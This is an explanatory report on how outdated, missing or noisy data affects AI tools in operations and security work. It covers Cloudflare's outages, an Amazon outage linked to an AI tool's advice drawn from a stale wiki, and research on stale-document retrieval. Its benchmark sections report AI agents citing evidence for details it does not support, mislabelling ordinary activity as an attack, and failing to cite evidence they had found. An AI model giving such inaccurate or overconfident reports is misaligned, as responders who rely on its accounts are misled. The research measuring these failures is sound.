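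A rule that rejects unreadable files also won't catch files that are readable but wrong. Cloudflare's new engineering standards forbid the code pattern that caused the November crash, and require services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state. AI reviewers flag code that may break these standards, and a person must then review it. This should prevent many crashes, but the hypothetical file with 120 features could still load without an error. The software could catch it by rejecting any file that lists the same feature twice. It could also score a saved sample of requests with both the old and new files, and reject the new file if the scores differed sharply.

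Stricter checks can also reject good updates. Suppose a check allows the number of features to grow by 10%, and engineers deliberately add 20 to the existing 60. The software would reject every new file and keep using the old one, perhaps for weeks, while everything appeared normal. Every rejection should therefore raise an alarm, and the old file should have a maximum age.

### When the last good version is out of date

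In November 2025 Cloudflare updated the feature file every few minutes, but released new versions of the model itself months or years apart. Pope announced in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* in August 2026 that the model now retrains continuously on live traffic, so that it can recognise a new bot technique in the week it appears. Better updates also mean that a customer loses more when they stop.

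Suppose that each day 2% of the bot traffic that an old model can still catch switches to a technique that it can't. After a week the model would miss about 13% of the traffic it used to catch, and after 30 days about 45%:

$$1 - 0.98^{7} \approx 13\%, \qquad 1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 45\%$$

If the system failed open instead, it would miss every bot. An aging model therefore remains better than no model at catching bots for quite a long time. But it could also start to block more real people, for example if a new browser behaves in ways that weren't in the model's training data.

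An average can hide a complete failure against one new attack. In October 2026 the PHP project, whose programming language runs a large share of the world's websites, fixed two critical flaws. Cloudflare (2026) had added firewall rules against them before the public announcement. The rules took effect at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, after Cloudflare had seen traffic aimed at the flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026). If a fault that morning had returned the firewall to the previous day's rules, it would have run normally and still stopped most older attacks, but without the new protection. A "last known good" version is one that worked when engineers last checked it, which is little evidence that it will stop an attack that began since.

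The fallback should therefore depend on what changed between the two versions. If the missing update contains protection against an attack in progress, the system should immediately warn operators which protection is missing. It might also apply that protection separately while engineers repair the rest of the file. An incident-response AI with an outdated list of malicious addresses should not clear an address just because the list doesn't include it.

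### Customers who would rather block

Cloudflare chose to let traffic through when Bot Management has no usable configuration. Pope's point that customers can tolerate an occasional bot, but that turning away a real visitor does more harm, supports this choice. The choice is reasonable for a news site, but a bank under attack from software that tries stolen passwords might prefer to close its login page for an hour.

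The choice depends on the share of bots in the traffic, $p$, and on two costs. Admitting a bot costs $c_b$ and blocking a person costs $c_p$. If the only options are to admit everyone or block everyone, blocking is cheaper when:

$$p\,c_b > (1-p)\,c_p$$

If bots make up 30% of traffic, blocking is the better choice only when admitting a bot does more than 2.3 times as much harm as blocking a person. If an attack raises the share to 95%, blocking is better even when admitting a bot does only a tenth as much harm. A customer's best choice can therefore change during an attack, which is also when an AI whose detector has failed is least able to estimate the share of bots, $p$.

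Another Cloudflare product, Access, behaved differently on 18 November. It checks users' identities before they open a company's internal applications. During the outage most new logins failed, and no one whose login failed reached an application. People who had already logged in could continue. Failing closed kept intruders out but also locked out employees, which is often the right trade-off for an identity check.

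Email Security kept delivering mail but lost one source of information about senders' addresses, so its spam detection became less accurate and some checks for newly registered domains did not run. Some automatic message moves also failed, and Cloudflare later reviewed and corrected all the affected messages. This was close to graceful degradation, though customers would also need to know at the time that the filter was weaker.

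After the second outage, Cloudflare said it would probably let customers choose whether some services fail open or closed. The choice is useful only if the customer makes it beforehand and the software stores it where it will survive the failure. A challenge can be a good compromise between the two, because people can pass a test that stops most bots. But Turnstile was down that day, so a customer relying on it could not have used this option.

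A customer can also fail open manually by routing visitors around Cloudflare, which restores the website but removes the filter. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations to ask after the outage, including who approved emergency routing changes and whether anyone planned to reverse them. An AI that recommends such a change should list the lost protections and set a time to restore them.

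### Gradual rollout and automatic rollback

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers. If a stage went badly, the release system could automatically restore the old version. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached 90% of servers within seconds.

On 5 December, before Cloudflare had fixed this, the shortcut caused another outage. Engineers were gradually rolling out protection against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned that tool off through the instant system. In the older proxy, turning it off made the software skip a rule, and later code crashed when it tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist. The outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic for 25 minutes. The newer proxy, which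 had crashed in November, was unaffected.

Cloudflare then built Snapstone, which releases configuration changes in stages, monitors the results and reverses changes that cause trouble. Cloudflare says a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

That seems likely for the crash, because error counts would rise at once. The older proxy's zeros are harder to detect, because a rollback triggered only by server errors would not react to them. The system also needs to monitor the scores and the number of people blocked. Pope reports that Cloudflare now watches score distributions and challenge outcomes when it adds new bot detections. It also runs each new model in shadow mode, where the model scores live traffic without affecting visitors.

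It also matters which customers receive a new feature file first. Cloudflare releases software to free customers before paying ones, but only customers on its Enterprise plan can write rules using the Bot Management score. If a new feature file followed the same route, the first stage might reveal a crash but could not reveal that Enterprise customers' rules were blocking real people.

Each new file also needs its own test. When a quarter of the database cluster was producing bad files, a single test had about a three-in-four chance of being run on a good one, and a pass would not have shown whether the file due five minutes later was good too.

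Testing in stages gives attackers more time to act. A rollout with four stages and a ten-minute wait between them leaves the last customers without a new protection for half an hour. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) argues that organisations trade such risks against each other and can't eliminate them. Cloudflare considers instant deployment useful but rarely necessary, and the PHP flaws may have been one of the rare cases. An emergency route is still worth having, but the December outage showed that engineers may also use it for a change that looks harmless.

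Delays can also affect a customer's own defences. On 25 November 2026 Cloudflare warned that changes to some customer lists and blocking rules might take effect late (APIStatus.watch, *Cloudflare incident on Nov 25, 2026*, 2026). An AI that added an attacker's address to such a list could have reported the attacker blocked while the network was still using the old list. The AI should check that the network is enforcing the new rule before reporting success, for example by sending a harmless test request that the rule should block.

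## Advice from an outdated document: the Amazon retail outage

In March 2026, an outdated instruction contributed to an outage on Amazon's shopping website. Amazon said that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki" (a set of web pages that employees write and edit themselves). An outdated instruction is harder for software to catch than a file that is too long, because the instruction is readable and was once correct.

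### What is known about the incident

Amazon gave this account in a rebuttal of the Financial Times, which had seen internal papers for a meeting on 10 March. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the papers described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the website had four high-severity incidents in one week, and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

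Amazon replied that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It called the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. That is hard to reconcile with its own account that the engineer was acting on an AI tool's advice.

The deleted line described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's rebuttal covers outages from about one week, so it mostly doesn't address the longer trend. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had an earlier outage in December after engineers let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes. Amazon called that a user error too.

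Amazon did not identify the outage or the tool in its statement. NDTV reports that internal documents obtained by Business Insider describe two outages that could be the one it meant. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost 120,000 orders as a result. Amazon's AI assistant Q helped trigger the error. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone made a change without formal approval. If only one incident involved AI, it was probably the one on 2 March, but Amazon has not confirmed this.

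Amazon also has not published the wiki page, its age, the engineer's question or the tool's answer. The answer matters most, because the engineer had a chance to notice the problem if the tool displayed a link to the page and the date of its last edit, but much less reason to doubt the advice if it displayed only a confident instruction. The type of tool is also unclear, since Roytburg quotes a version of the statement with "an agent" where Amazon's page now has "an AI tool".

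### Why it could happen in a SOC

The outage was an operations failure, not a cyberattack, but security runbooks can go out of date in the same way. *FixItFlow* (2026) lists outdated commands and missing steps among common faults in troubleshooting guides. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network and IT operations, gives the example of a runbook that goes stale after a change in logging. If engineers have renamed a log field and the runbook still uses the old name, the AI's query may return no results and no error, as some queries did in the SilentProbe tests.

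Some designs give written procedures extra weight. *SiriusHelper* (2026), an assistant for people who run large data platforms, treats them as its top-priority source for troubleshooting. This is reasonable because experienced operators have checked the procedures, but it means an outdated procedure can take precedence over a newer document.

A bad instruction may also be harder to notice in a SOC than in online retail. Amazon could see failed checkouts and lost orders, but if an AI takes a containment step that no longer works, the attacker carries on and there may be no error to alert anyone.

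### How an old page becomes current advice

A language model's training doesn't cover a company's internal procedures, so many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software splits documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and pastes them into the model's prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer.

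This ranking does not account for a page's age, so an old page can rank above its replacement, for example because it contains the old service name that the engineer typed. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, tested this problem on 4,500 published descriptions of software vulnerabilities. For five queries, such as one for the latest SQL injection flaws, ranking by similarity never put the newest relevant entry in the top ten, and in one case it placed that entry 2,173rd.

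Grofsky then added a bonus for recent documents:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{similarity} + (1-\alpha) \times 0.5^{\,\text{age}/h}$$

Here α is the weight on similarity, and the bonus halves every $h$ days. With α at 0.7 and $h$ at 14, the newest entry reached the top ten for two of the five queries. Lowering α to 0.3 raised that to three, but 68% of the top ten results were then relevant, compared with 84% for similarity alone. Five queries are too few to give reliable rates.

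A recency bonus can also do harm, because many old runbooks are still correct. Suppose a correct two-year-old runbook has a similarity of 0.82 and a chat message from yesterday has 0.60. With the first of Grofsky's settings, the runbook scores 0.57 and the chat message 0.71, so the AI would receive the chat message first.

Once the old passage is in the prompt, the model can easily present it as current. For example, a company's 2023 runbook might say, "To contain a stolen account, disable it in the office directory," but the company has since moved its sign-ins to a cloud service. Nothing in the wording shows that the instruction is outdated, and the software may have dropped the page's date when splitting it into passages. If the model repeats the instruction and an analyst follows it, the attacker stays signed in to the cloud service.

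Amazon said the tool "inferred" the bad advice, so the wiki may never have contained it. The tool may have derived it from several outdated facts. In that case, searching the wiki for the wrong instruction would not find the pages that need correcting.

### How often models follow outdated documents

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 answers that had changed over time in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They first asked each model the corresponding questions without a document and kept only those it answered correctly. Then they asked those questions again, each with one outdated document from a real official source.

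In the main test, the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. Llama-3.1-70B gave wrong answers to 58 of the 64 medical questions it had previously answered correctly (91%), and Qwen2.5-72B did so on 47 of 55 (85%). GPT-5.5 answered nearly every medical question correctly without a document, but one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 answers.

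With the instruction to follow the document, two smaller models lost 66% and 75% of their correct medical answers, up from 30% and 37% without it. A company could easily give its assistant such an instruction, because retrieval is meant to make the model use company documents instead of its memory.

The four open models that the researchers tested in every field did better on software, where they lost 17% to 35% of their correct answers. Losses may be higher with an internal wiki, because the test covered public software, which the models could already answer questions about correctly. A model can't answer from its training which server a hospital ward uses, so it has no basis for rejecting an outdated page. Switching retrieval off would also remove the benefit of up-to-date documents, which corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers that the models had got wrong on their own.

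In a separate experiment, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether dates help by showing models the same old document twice, once with a current date before the advice changed and once with a current date after the change. Qwen2.5-72B correctly switched answers in 6 of 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. Smaller models improved much less.

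Asking a model to identify outdated documents was unreliable too. One Llama model labelled every outdated medical document as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Models sometimes followed a document even after recognising that it might be outdated. The tests used short questions rather than investigations. The researchers tested the commercial models in June 2026, so later ones may do better.

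### A three-day-old inventory

Asset records can go stale much faster than runbooks. Office networks often lend a computer an address for a limited time and later give the same address to another computer. Suppose that 10% of these assignments change each day. The chance that an assignment has stayed the same for three days is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, so the chance that a three-day-old inventory points to the wrong machine is:

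$$1 - 0.9^{3} = 1 - 0.729 \approx 27\%$$

On Thursday an alert reports malicious traffic from an address that Monday's inventory assigns to a nurse's laptop. If the AI isolates the laptop, there is a 27% chance that it has cut off the wrong computer and left the infected one running. It would still record the isolation as successful. If it handled ten such alerts this way, it would have about a 4% chance of isolating the right machine every time.

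This assumes that every assignment is equally likely to change. In a real hospital, servers may keep their addresses for years while visitors' laptops get new ones daily. If the same tenth of the machines changed address every day and the rest never did, the average rate of change would still be 10% a day, but the inventory would be wrong for almost all of that tenth and right for the rest. An AI that used only the average would rely far too much on the laptop records and too little on the server records.

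### Dates, owners and expiry limits

A date on each document is the simplest defence, but it has to be the right date. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) points out that the latest timestamp identifies the current fact only if it records when the fact was true, not when the software indexed the document. Moving a wiki to new software might stamp every page with the same day. Correcting a spelling mistake can also make a three-year-old procedure look new. A runbook should therefore show when someone last checked that its steps work.

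Ahmed and colleagues also used dates to rank documents before the model saw them. This cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It did little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the ranking. *TimelyRAG* (2026) tested a stricter filter, which discards every document whose period of validity doesn't match the question, in a comparison on changing laws, company rules and similar documents. It found that a softer score combining time and relevance worked better than the deployable alternatives.

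The experiment with explicit end dates suggests a better label, such as "do not use after 1 June; replaced by the cloud sign-in runbook". But someone has to know that the procedure has changed and add the label, so it will be missing from pages that nobody has realised are out of date, which are often the most dangerous.

Giving each document a named owner makes one person responsible for such updates. But owners change jobs, and a busy owner may renew a page without testing it. The AI can help by reporting steps that failed. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2026) describes an agent at AWS that guides an operator through a runbook, evaluates the outcome and suggests edits where it found gaps. This feedback improves runbooks that people use often, but a runbook for a rare attack may go untested for years.

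Expiry limits don't depend on anyone noticing a change. The right limit depends on how quickly the fact changes. If a share $r$ of records changes each day and the SOC accepts a share $e$ of wrong ones, the maximum age in days is:

$$t = \frac{\ln(1-e)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

With invented rates of change and a tolerance of 1%, the limits range from hours to months:

| Record | Share that changes each day | Wrong after three days | Maximum age |
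|---|---|---|---|
| Address of an office laptop | 10% | 27% | 2.3 hours |
| Owner of a server | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10 days |
| Address of a fixed server | 0.01% | 0.03% | 100 days |

The formula works badly when many records change at once. If a hospital gives all its servers new addresses over one weekend, a 100-day limit offers no protection on Monday. A major change should therefore cancel the affected records immediately, whatever their age. Expiry can also remove the only runbook for an attack in progress. The AI would do better to show an analyst the expired runbook with a clear warning, and not carry out its steps automatically.

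### A live check before acting

Before isolating the laptop, the AI should check the network's address service to see which machine has the address now. This removes most of the risk from an old inventory, because at the same 10% daily rate, the chance that the assignment changes in the five minutes between the check and the isolation is about 0.04%.

But the current holder may not be the machine that caused the alert. If an alert from Monday is handled on Thursday, perhaps because its logs arrived late, a live check may identify an uninvolved computer. The AI should first use the address service's history to find out which machine had the address at the time of the attack. It can then find that machine by a permanent identifier, such as its serial number, and isolate it wherever it is now. If the history is missing, the AI should escalate rather than guess from the inventory.

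The address service might also be down during an attack, and an infected computer could return a false name if the AI queried it directly. Even a correct answer confirms only that the AI has the right target, not that isolation is the right response or that no patient monitor depends on the machine.

A live check of a runbook step tests whether the instruction still works. In the stolen-account example, the AI could look up which service handled the attacker's latest sign-in before disabling anything, and afterwards check whether the account was still active. Some steps, such as deleting data or restarting a critical server, are too risky to test this way.

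Human review can catch some of what these checks miss. After the March outages, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, according to internal documents described in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. NDTV reports that engineers needed two people to review each change. A second reviewer helps only if they check the advice against something other than the same wiki; otherwise both people can approve the same outdated instruction.

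## Investigating the same attack with different logs: APTInvestBench

In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate the same simulated attacks several times, each time with different logs. This lets researchers compare the verdicts an AI reaches with and without particular logs. They can't make that comparison for September 2024, because the logs Microsoft lost can't be restored.

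The attacks are advanced persistent threats (APTs), in which a skilled attacker moves through an organisation's systems in many steps while trying to stay unnoticed. Wang and colleagues screened 6,217 published reports on APTs and used some of them to build 56 simulated attacks. For each attack, their software generated computer, network and application logs that also include ordinary activity. Fewer than 0.07% of the 16.4 million records come from an attack. Each attack has up to seven versions of its logs, for a total of 370 cases.

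The main study used ten of the attacks because running every agent on every case would have been expensive. It compared eleven language models from OpenAI, MiniMax and DeepSeek in the same agent framework, the software that carries out a model's searches and returns the results. It also compared four frameworks (Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode and Ref-ReAct), all using the model MiniMax-M3.

### The agent's task

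Each investigation starts with three alerts, one from the attack and two from ordinary activity. The agent is not told which is which. It receives a list of the available log sources and a read-only tool for searching them. Its instructions include a warning that an alert may be real even if the records behind it are missing.

The agent then writes a report, in which it must cite supporting records for each attacker action it claims. Guesses go in a separate list of hypotheses, and gaps in the evidence go in a list of uncertainties, so the agent always has a place to record what it cannot prove.

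### Seven versions of the logs

The table shows what each version contains and what share of the attackers' actions in the ten attacks can be proved from it.

| Version | What the agent can search | Actions the logs can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything | 97.3% |
| Endpoint only | Records made on individual computers, including the connections they noted themselves | 85.3% |
| Network only | Records made by network equipment and sensors | 37.3% |
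| Tiered retention | The last 8 hours of endpoint logs, 6 of network and application logs, and 4 of logs from the network's edge | 65.3% |
| Group sampling | Network records thinned at random, with each group of related records having a 50% chance of staying | 94.7% |
| Targeted suppression | Everything except key evidence of one chosen action | 85.3% |
| Matched removal | Everything except an equal number of irrelevant records | 97.3% |

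Endpoint logs are clearly more valuable here than network logs, but only the network logs contain the proof for 12% of the actions. The retention periods are far shorter than in a real SOC, but so are the attacks, half of which last less than five hours.

Targeted suppression imitates an attacker who erases selected records. Wang and colleagues chose one action in each attack and removed records until the logs could no longer prove it happened. Removing any records changes what a search returns, which might itself change how an agent investigates. The matched version controls for this by removing the same number of records from the same log, with similar times and sizes, but only from ordinary activity. If agents do worse after suppression than after matched removal, the likely cause is the lost evidence rather than just a shorter log.

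All seven versions contain accurate records. The benchmark tests missing data, not data that are late, stale or malformed.

### When the evidence is enough

One relevant record often proves very little. Suppose one record shows that process 4120 created a suspicious file, and another shows that process 4120 was the web server. Proving that the web server created the file requires both records. With full logs, 70% of the provable actions need at least two records. An action may also be provable in several ways, for example if two sensors recorded it.

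Wang and colleagues therefore listed the sufficient sets for each action. A sufficient set is a group of records that together prove the action. A collection of records $S$ supports an action $q$ if it contains every record in at least one of the action's sufficient sets:

$$\phi_q(S) = 1 \text{ if } B \subseteq S \text{ for some sufficient set } B \text{ of } q, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

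They applied this test to the available logs, then to the records that the agent's searches returned, and finally to the records cited in its report. This gives four counts:

- $N$ is the number of actions in the attack.
- $R$ is the number that the available logs can prove (the recoverable actions).
- $O$ is the number for which the agent's searches returned a sufficient set.
- $K$ is the number for which the report cites a sufficient set.

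For example, suppose an attacker takes ten actions inside a hospital's network. The hospital kept no logs of two of them, so $R$ is 8. The proof of another two is on a file server that the agent never searched, so $O$ is 6. The report cites sufficient evidence for only three, so $K$ is 3:

$$\frac{K}{N} = \frac{R}{N} \times \frac{O}{R} \times \frac{K}{O} = \frac{8}{10} \times \frac{6}{8} \times \frac{3}{6} = 30\%$$

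The hospital needs the three factors, not just the 30%, to know what to fix. It lost two actions because logs were absent, two because the agent did not find the evidence, and three because the agent found the evidence but did not cite it in the report. More logging would help only with the first two actions. The hospital could reduce the largest loss, the three uncited actions, without collecting more data.

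A record counts as "found" if a search returned its identifier, perhaps with a shortened preview, whether or not the model read or understood it. The researchers separately checked 38 actions that agents had found but not properly cited, and confirmed that the full text of the evidence had appeared in the search results for 25 of them.

### How much the agents found and cited

On average, the eleven models found sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the recoverable actions and cited it for 25.0%. Results ranged from MiniMax-M2, which found evidence for 18.3% and cited it for 4.3%, to OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, which found it for 75.5% and cited it for 48.2%. Four older MiniMax models lower these averages. The other seven found sufficient evidence for about 57% of the actions on average and cited it for about 36%.

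Even GPT-6-Astra lost a lot at every stage. Across all seven versions of the logs, it had 340 opportunities to prove an action:

| Outcome for GPT-6-Astra | Share of opportunities |
|---|---|
| The logs could not prove the action | 18% |
| The logs could, but the agent did not find the evidence | 20% |
| The agent found the evidence but did not properly cite it | 22% |
| The report cited sufficient evidence | 39% |

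A SOC that blamed every gap in these reports on missing logs would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

The agents did much more than look up the alerts. With full logs, those first lookups alone provided enough evidence to prove 16.4% of the recoverable actions, while GPT-6-Astra found proof of 80.3%. But across the seven versions, its reports did not cite enough evidence for 22.5% of the actions that the first lookups had already proved.

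The eleven models had particular trouble with evidence spread over two records. When a single record was enough, they found it 60% of the time and cited it 43% of the time. When proof required two complementary records, they found both 28% of the time and cited both 12% of the time.

Some omissions are little more than clerical errors. In one investigation, GPT-6-Astra found proof of all 13 actions but properly cited it for only ten. The report cited one of the missing records in the description of a program instead of under the action it supported. Such misplaced citations explain only a small part of the problem. When Wang and colleagues also counted citations outside the reports' hypotheses, the cited share rose by less than two percentage points in each of the four frameworks.

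### What happened without the network logs

To measure the effect of losing the network logs, Wang and colleagues used only the 41 actions that the endpoint logs could still prove. Across eleven models, this gave 451 pairs of results. The reports cited sufficient evidence in 124 cases (27.5%) with full logs and 117 (25.9%) with endpoint logs only, an apparently small drop of 1.6 percentage points.

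But 44 of the original 124 (35.5%) no longer had sufficient evidence, while 37 others gained it. In incident response, the gains do not make up for the losses. If a report gains proof of how the attacker got in but loses proof that they reached the backup server, the team may restore its systems from damaged backups.

The missing logs may not have caused all 44 losses. An agent can investigate identical logs differently each time, and the study did not measure how much results vary when the same agent repeats a case. In the matched version, where the researchers removed only irrelevant records, 21 of 81 previously supported results (26%) still lost their support, which gives a rough idea of that variation.

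The reasons for the losses differed, however. Without the network logs, agents failed to find the evidence for 32 of the 124 results (26%). After the removal of irrelevant records, this happened for only 5 of 81 (6%), and the other losses occurred in the report. Losing the network logs therefore seems to have disrupted the search, even for evidence that was still available. The two comparisons cover different sets of attacks, so the percentages are not exactly comparable.

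The average also combines two very different groups of models. The published counts for each model give these results:

| | Five OpenAI models | Six MiniMax and DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Cited with full logs | 39% | 18% |
| Cited with endpoint logs only | 43% | 11% |
| Lost support without network logs | 16 of 80 (20%) | 28 of 44 (64%) |
| Lost support after removal of irrelevant records | 10 of 55 (18%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |

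Losing the network logs disrupted the OpenAI models barely more than losing irrelevant records did, and their overall results improved slightly. GPT-6-Astra lost support for one of 20 actions. The other six models lost support for most of the actions they had supported. The four frameworks tested with MiniMax-M3 showed a similar fall, from 40% cited with full logs to 15% with endpoint logs only. So neither the 1.6-point fall nor the 35.5% loss is a good estimate for any particular system. A SOC would need to test its own model and framework and compare the results action by action.

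### Searching for a source that was not there

The researchers also looked at 32 actions for which the relevant endpoint records were the same in both versions. MiniMax-M3 found sufficient evidence for 62.5% of them with full logs but 40.6% with endpoint logs. All five OpenAI models found sufficient evidence for more of the actions with endpoint logs, perhaps because there were fewer other records to search.

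One investigation shows that an agent can miss evidence when other logs are removed, even though the evidence is still available. In a reconstruction of a 2019 attack, endpoint records proved that a web server program had created a file called error2.aspx. With full logs, an agent using MiniMax-M3 in the Ref-ReAct framework searched the affected computer's records and found this proof before it had seen any network data. With endpoint logs only, the same agent queried a web-access log that was unavailable and never found the endpoint records.

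The agent had a list of the available sources, so it could have detected that the log was missing. Its mistake was following a plan that no longer suited the data. A simple improvement would be to have the search tool reject queries to missing sources with an error that lists the available ones. The agent should also return to any question it tried to answer from a missing source and look for another way to answer it.

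GPT-5.6-Sol handled a similar problem well. It had only network logs to investigate an attack involving malware called Spyder, so its searches for two of the alerts returned nothing. It followed the third alert to a suspicious website and cited evidence of traffic to and from the site. It did not invent programs that might have run on the infected computer, and it listed data theft as a hypothesis.

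The attack had ten actions, but only seven were recoverable from the logs. The AI system's report cited sufficient evidence for six of those seven, so it scored 86% on the recoverable actions and 60% on the whole attack. An analyst who sees only the 86% might wrongly think that the investigation was nearly complete.

### What happened when evidence was suppressed

An agent can tell from a list of sources that there are no network logs, but not that someone erased a dozen records from an otherwise intact log.

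Wang and colleagues first checked whether suppressing the evidence of one action affected the rest of the investigation. Compared with matched removal, the share of other actions that the reports properly cited fell by 12.5 percentage points for MiniMax-M3, rose by 18.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and did not change for GPT-5.5 or GPT-6-Astra. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that much of the difference came from variation between runs.

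The researchers reviewed 56 reports by MiniMax-M3 in the four frameworks to see whether the agents still claimed an action after its evidence was suppressed. Half the reports came from investigations with suppressed evidence and half from the matched controls. The agents left out the chosen action in 21 of the 28 suppression cases, but also in 18 of the 28 controls. Most of these omissions are therefore not signs of careful abstention, since the agents usually missed the action even when the evidence was available.

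Only four of the control reports cited complete evidence for the chosen action. In all four cases, the matching report written with the evidence suppressed left the action out. A cautious agent should do this, but four cases are too few to show that MiniMax-M3 does so reliably. The report should also point out the gap if the surrounding records suggest that something is missing.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

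Seventeen of the 56 reports did mention the chosen action. The researchers found an unsupported detail in five of these, found no further problem in four, and could not decide about the other eight, so the true number with an unsupported detail could be from 5 to 13. These judgments were preliminary, and no independent reviewers checked them.

All five unsupported details were in the seven reports that cited only part of the necessary evidence. This suggests that partial evidence is especially risky, because the model can begin an account of the attack but lacks the evidence to complete it. One report claimed that a program contacted an outside server every ten minutes, but the two connections cited were almost 75 minutes apart.

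An AI system can also exaggerate what a genuine record proves. A Windows record of a new scheduled task shows that someone created the task and when it should run, but it doesn't prove that the task ever ran. If the AI reports that the task ran, a response team may waste hours looking for the effects.

Another report had both kinds of failure. MiniMax-M3, running in OpenCode, searched for a suspicious website in the Spyder case and received complete evidence of five of the attacker's actions, but it did not properly cite any of them. It also described an ordinary command on a local computer as server-side request forgery, an attack in which someone tricks a server into sending requests for them.

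The benchmark's main score would count the five omissions but not the false accusation. $K/R$ measures how many real actions a report supports with evidence, and false claims do not lower it. A report with ten proven actions and five invented ones would score the same as a report with only the ten proven actions. The score therefore does not directly measure how often an AI gives a confident wrong answer when data are missing.

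Across the 47 cases in the study that all the models shared, GPT-6-Astra's claims cited no records of ordinary activity, while GPT-5.6-Sol's cited 30 and GPT-5.6-Luna's cited 250. These counts are only indirect evidence of error. An ordinary record may give useful context, but citing one can also mean that the agent has mistaken normal activity for part of the attack.

Filtering by the models' own confidence ratings did not reliably remove these citations. The researchers deleted every claim that a model had rated below 0.9 out of 1. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this removed 57% of the ordinary records it had cited, but also more than half of the actions it had properly supported. For GPT-5.6-Luna, it removed only 14% of the ordinary records. A SOC that acted only on high-confidence claims would therefore get very different protection depending on the model.

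### Fewer kinds of log, with fixed rules

Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) also varied the available logs in *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, but they used fixed rules instead of a language model to find the attack. Their dataset, SynthChain, contains seven software supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker hides malicious code in software that the victim installs. The rules checked for up to five kinds of step, such as installing a package, downloading a file or sending data out.

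The rules found 39.1% of the expected steps with the best single source and 48.1% with every source, so they still missed more than half. The first figure covers six of the attacks and the second covers all seven, so the improvement is only approximate.

Three attacks on Linux systems had 11 expected steps in total, and the percentages for them convert into exact counts. The computers' audit logs alone revealed one step, records from the network monitor Zeek revealed three, and the two together revealed four. The best pair of sources revealed seven, as many as all the sources together. Tan and colleagues report that using two sources improves results by a factor of about 1.6, but that figure compares the best pairs on these three attacks with the best single sources on six attacks.

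The paper's broader conclusion, that the choice of sources matters more than the number, is more convincing. Two logs help most when they record different steps and share an identifier, such as a process or connection number, that links their records. Without a shared identifier, an investigator may see a download in one log and a new program in another but be unable to show that they are connected. In this study, the rules could not fully trace any of the eight links between steps. Four were plausible from their timing, and the other four were gaps.

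The logs often contained evidence of the steps that the rules had failed to find. Tan and colleagues manually checked 14 of the missed steps and found that the rules were too narrow to recognise the evidence in ten cases and that the evidence was ambiguous in the other four. In the terms used by Wang and colleagues, much of the loss was in finding the evidence rather than in its availability. Without the manual check, a SOC might have bought more logging when it needed better detection rules.

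However, with two or more sources, the rules never labeled ordinary activity as a step in the attack. Their reconstructions were incomplete, but that is often safer than a complete reconstruction with false steps.

Tan and colleagues also deleted random records from every source. When only a quarter of the records remained, combinations of three or more sources kept a larger share of their original performance than single sources did. This is a reason to keep several overlapping sources even if they add little when the logs are complete. The result does not show that they would help against an attacker who erases the same event from all of them.

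### More noise, or no evidence at all

Even when the logs are complete, evidence is effectively missing if the agent never finds it among the other records. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DiagChain* with 23 sets of logs from public datasets, making three versions of each for a total of 69 cases. The clean version contained only the core evidence, the noisy version added ordinary activity, and the raw version included much more of the original logs. No version left out a particular kind of log.

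APTInvestBench tested six configurations of language models on 849 attack steps. On average across the six, the agents saw no evidence for 12% of the steps in the clean version and 31% in the raw version.

GPT-5.5 did best but reconstructed only 39.6% of the steps without an error. Its most common error was putting steps in the wrong order, which affected 31% of them. In one case it found all nine steps but placed a password-guessing attack before two suspicious sign-ins that came first in the reference timeline. The model's order fits the usual pattern, in which attackers guess a password before they sign in, but a response team that relied on it could start searching for the break-in too late in the logs.

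Smaller models more often failed to use the evidence they had retrieved. Llama4-17b-Scout retrieved evidence for another 44% of the steps but did not cite any of it for those steps. Returning more records per search did not solve this problem. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of records per search from 32 to 64 for GLM-5.2, the share of steps for which it retrieved evidence rose from 74% to 85%, but the share of the relevant evidence that it retrieved but left out also rose, from 12% to 21%.

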